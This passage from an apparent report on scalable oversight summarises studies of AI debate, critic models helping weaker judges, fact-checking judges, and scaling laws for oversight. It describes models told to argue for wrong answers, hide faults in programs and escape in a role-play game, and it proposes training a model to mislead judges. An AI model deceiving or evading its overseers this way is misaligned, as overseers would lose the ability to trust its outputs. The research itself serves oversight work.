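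Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and even then the weakest judge gained nothing. Every judge did better with the text itself than with debate. On text-only tasks without hidden information, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made the weakest and strongest judges worse. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so their arguments gave it little new information.

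Debate had a clearer advantage when advisers could argue for their own answers. An open consultant convinced the judge about as easily when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, the judge noticed wrong answers much more often but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. A judge used for training should accept those extra rejections if the alternative is rewarding a model for its mistakes.

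These studies also used judges who had no strong opinion at the start. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, on which many already had views. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between models, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Debate can therefore help people who start with mistaken views, but 70% accuracy is far too low for judging the leaves of a tree in which every leaf must be right.

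Unlike Ought's test with film reviews, none of these studies built an argument tree. Their judges read whole transcripts instead of ruling on one small claim.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied debate as a source of reward labels, the verdicts that decide which outputs a model learns to repeat. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and the forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they used tasks where the judge could see everything but might not be able to check it.

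A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer. A copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own answer with no critic. This was a tougher baseline than the 2023 consultancy because the proposer never had to argue for an answer it would have rejected. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from example grids and produce the exact output for a new grid.

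The scores are macro-F1, not accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "right" and one for "wrong". The F1 score for "wrong" combines the share of answers marked "wrong" that really are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are marked "wrong". The score for "right" works the same way. If 74% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 43 out of 100, because it never catches a wrong answer.

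| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone by the proposer | Solved alone by the judge | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

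The last two differences are too small to distinguish from zero. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone doesn't explain where debate helped. Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the first three pairs from the others. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objection for itself.

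In one programming problem, the task was to find a tree (a network of branching points) whose branches had a given total size. The proposer's program tested whether the total was possible, but the test let some impossible totals through. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that with three points the total can't be less than 5, so a total of 3 is impossible. The judge worked through this small case and rejected the program.

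In another problem, gpt-oss-120B correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge dismissed the objection after writing a table of checks that included a special case for zero, but the program had no such case. In a sample of its correct verdicts, this judge did its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one, when it more often summarised the arguments instead.

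The size of the gain depended on the baseline. The table gives macro-F1 scores for Qwen3.5-122B's answers to the programming problems.

| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B, original instructions | Qwen3.5-35B, simpler instructions | Qwen3.5-122B, original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| The answer and the proposer's defence | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| The answer and one critique | 84.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
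| Full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |

The original instructions told the judge to be sceptical of the proposer's defence, which made the smaller judge reject many correct answers. With simpler instructions, the gain from debate fell by about half, to 7.3 points, although debate itself did no worse. A stronger judge reduced the gain to 3.3 points. Teams that compare a careful new method with a badly instructed judge can easily mistake the difference for progress.

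The researchers also added a second independent consultant to match some of the computing power. This did not clearly improve the larger judge's score, and it lowered the smaller judge's score by almost six points. One critique worked as well as a full debate, so the benefit came from the critic's independent check rather than the extra argument. A single objection that a judge can test resembles a single disputed leaf, so this result is more relevant to argument trees than the earlier debates about stories.

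Five pairs of models are too few to establish the two conditions as a rule, and all the tasks had answers that a program could check. In a pilot with mathematics problems, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, so a critic could find a real error without showing that the answer was wrong.

### Letting the judge check a few facts

One small experiment imitates the five-step cycle's limited supply of human answers more closely than any other known test. A researcher had a language model write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds, with 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B could read the descriptions and debated each question three times, one arguing for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. The judge couldn't read the descriptions, but it could submit a few factual claims from the debate to another copy of the model,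 which could read them and was instructed to reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure is based on 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which is based on 39.

| Questions the judge could ask | Judge with 70 billion parameters | Judge with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
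| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Allowing a few checks made both judges worse. The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with them, and found two main causes.

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began when the honest debater made a true or roughly true claim and the source called it false. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid and didn't mention a dispute. The source should have replied "not addressed" but replied "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

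About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes came from checking a true but irrelevant claim made by the dishonest debater. The source confirmed the claim, and the judge took this as support for the wrong answer.

The researcher thinks the first cause is mostly a fault in the experiment and expects the second to become rarer as judges improve, but notes that people make both kinds of mistake. The increase for the larger judge is too big to be chance. For the smaller judge, the rise from 18.6% to 21.4% could easily be chance, and even the rise to 26.1% is uncertain because the same questions appear three times. There were no dishonest wins in 39 debates, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, so the experiment doesn't show that 20 questions are better than none.

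The larger judge was also right 98% of the time without any checks, which left almost no room for improvement. The judge never saw the two answers without a debate, so some of its accuracy may have come from the wording of the answers. Checks might have helped on a harder set of questions.

An argument tree would prevent the second kind of mistake if its splits were sound. The combination rule fixes in advance how each answer can affect the root, so confirming an irrelevant fact has no effect. But the first kind does more damage in a tree where every claim must hold, because a single mistaken "no" decides the root. So people who answer leaves need to be able to reply that the material doesn't settle the question, and a precise leaf shouldn't include an extra detail such as "without dispute" unless the conclusion depends on it.

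### What happens as the gap in ability grows

Most of these tests used one or two judges that were somewhat weaker than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as that gap widens. They had many pairs of models play four games, with one model as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it.

They measured ability with Elo scores, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer has a score of G in a game and its opponent a score of H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

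1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer whose score equals its opponent's has a 50% chance of winning, and one 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Each model also had a general ability score from a public website where people compare models' replies. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to show how skill at overseeing and at defeating oversight rose with general ability. If the overseers' line is steep and their opponents' line is flat, oversight gets easier as all models improve. Debate had this pattern on most of its question sets. In the game where a model hides a fault in a program, the opponents improved faster, mainly because stronger models more often produced a faulty program that still worked.

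They then used the lines to estimate whether a trusted model could oversee one with a general score 400 points higher. It could do this directly or in smaller steps, in which each model, once overseen, helps oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so splitting the gap helps only if the smaller steps are much more likely to succeed. The table gives the estimated success rate for the best number of steps.

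| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate was less than two points better than guessing, though Elasky and colleagues describe it as the most successful of the four games. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other three.

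The figures are extrapolated from simple games and assume that the steps don't affect each other. Engels and colleagues told models to deceive rather than training them to do so. The estimates are more useful as a reason to test gaps of several sizes than as a forecast for any real system. A procedure that works with a slightly weaker judge may have no effect with a much weaker one.

### A checklist for testing the full cycle

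A team could start with programming or mathematics, where programs and experts can check the leaves as well as the root. It should use new questions so that the model can't have memorised the answers. If each condition has separate questions, the team would need about 250 per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 85% accuracy from 75%, and about 900 to distinguish 85% from 80%. Each condition that uses people would cost $70,000 for 250 questions, at four human answers per question and $70 per answer.

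1. Root accuracy per human answer. The team should record accuracy after zero, one, two, four and more human answers, and compare it with the accuracy from the same number of answers to randomly chosen leaves. If the model's probabilities for the tutoring tree are right, always answering "unsound" would be right 73% of the time with no human help. Correct answers to the four doubtful leaves would raise this to 97%, while correct answers to four random leaves would raise it only to 74%. The team should also report accuracy separately for true and false roots, because a high overall figure can come from giving the same answer every time.

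2. The rate of false unflagged premises. After the non-experts have finished, experts should judge every leaf that the model answered itself. They should count the false ones, note which of them would change the root, and list any conditions that the tree left out. A correct root isn't enough, as the mathematics pilot showed, because the steps below it may still be wrong.

3. Accuracy by depth. The same questions should have trees with no splits, one level and two or more, with equal reading time for the people involved. The team can then replace all the leaf answers with the experts' answers and calculate the root again. If a wrong root becomes right, the leaf answers were at fault. If it stays wrong, the fault is in a split or a combination rule. This would tell developers whether to pay for better answers or train the model to write better trees.

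4. Results against a model trained to mislead. Most of the studies above only told a model to argue for a wrong answer, and GPT-4 did this badly. The team should reward a model for getting false roots accepted, while keeping the people's instructions and the rules fixed, and see how its success rate changes during training. Such a model might leave a false premise unflagged and use up the human answers on harmless true ones. It should also write the context that people read with each leaf. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones when people had little confidence in their own view, which is likely to be common with flagged leaves. Confident people weren't safe either, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong before any model had spoken to them.
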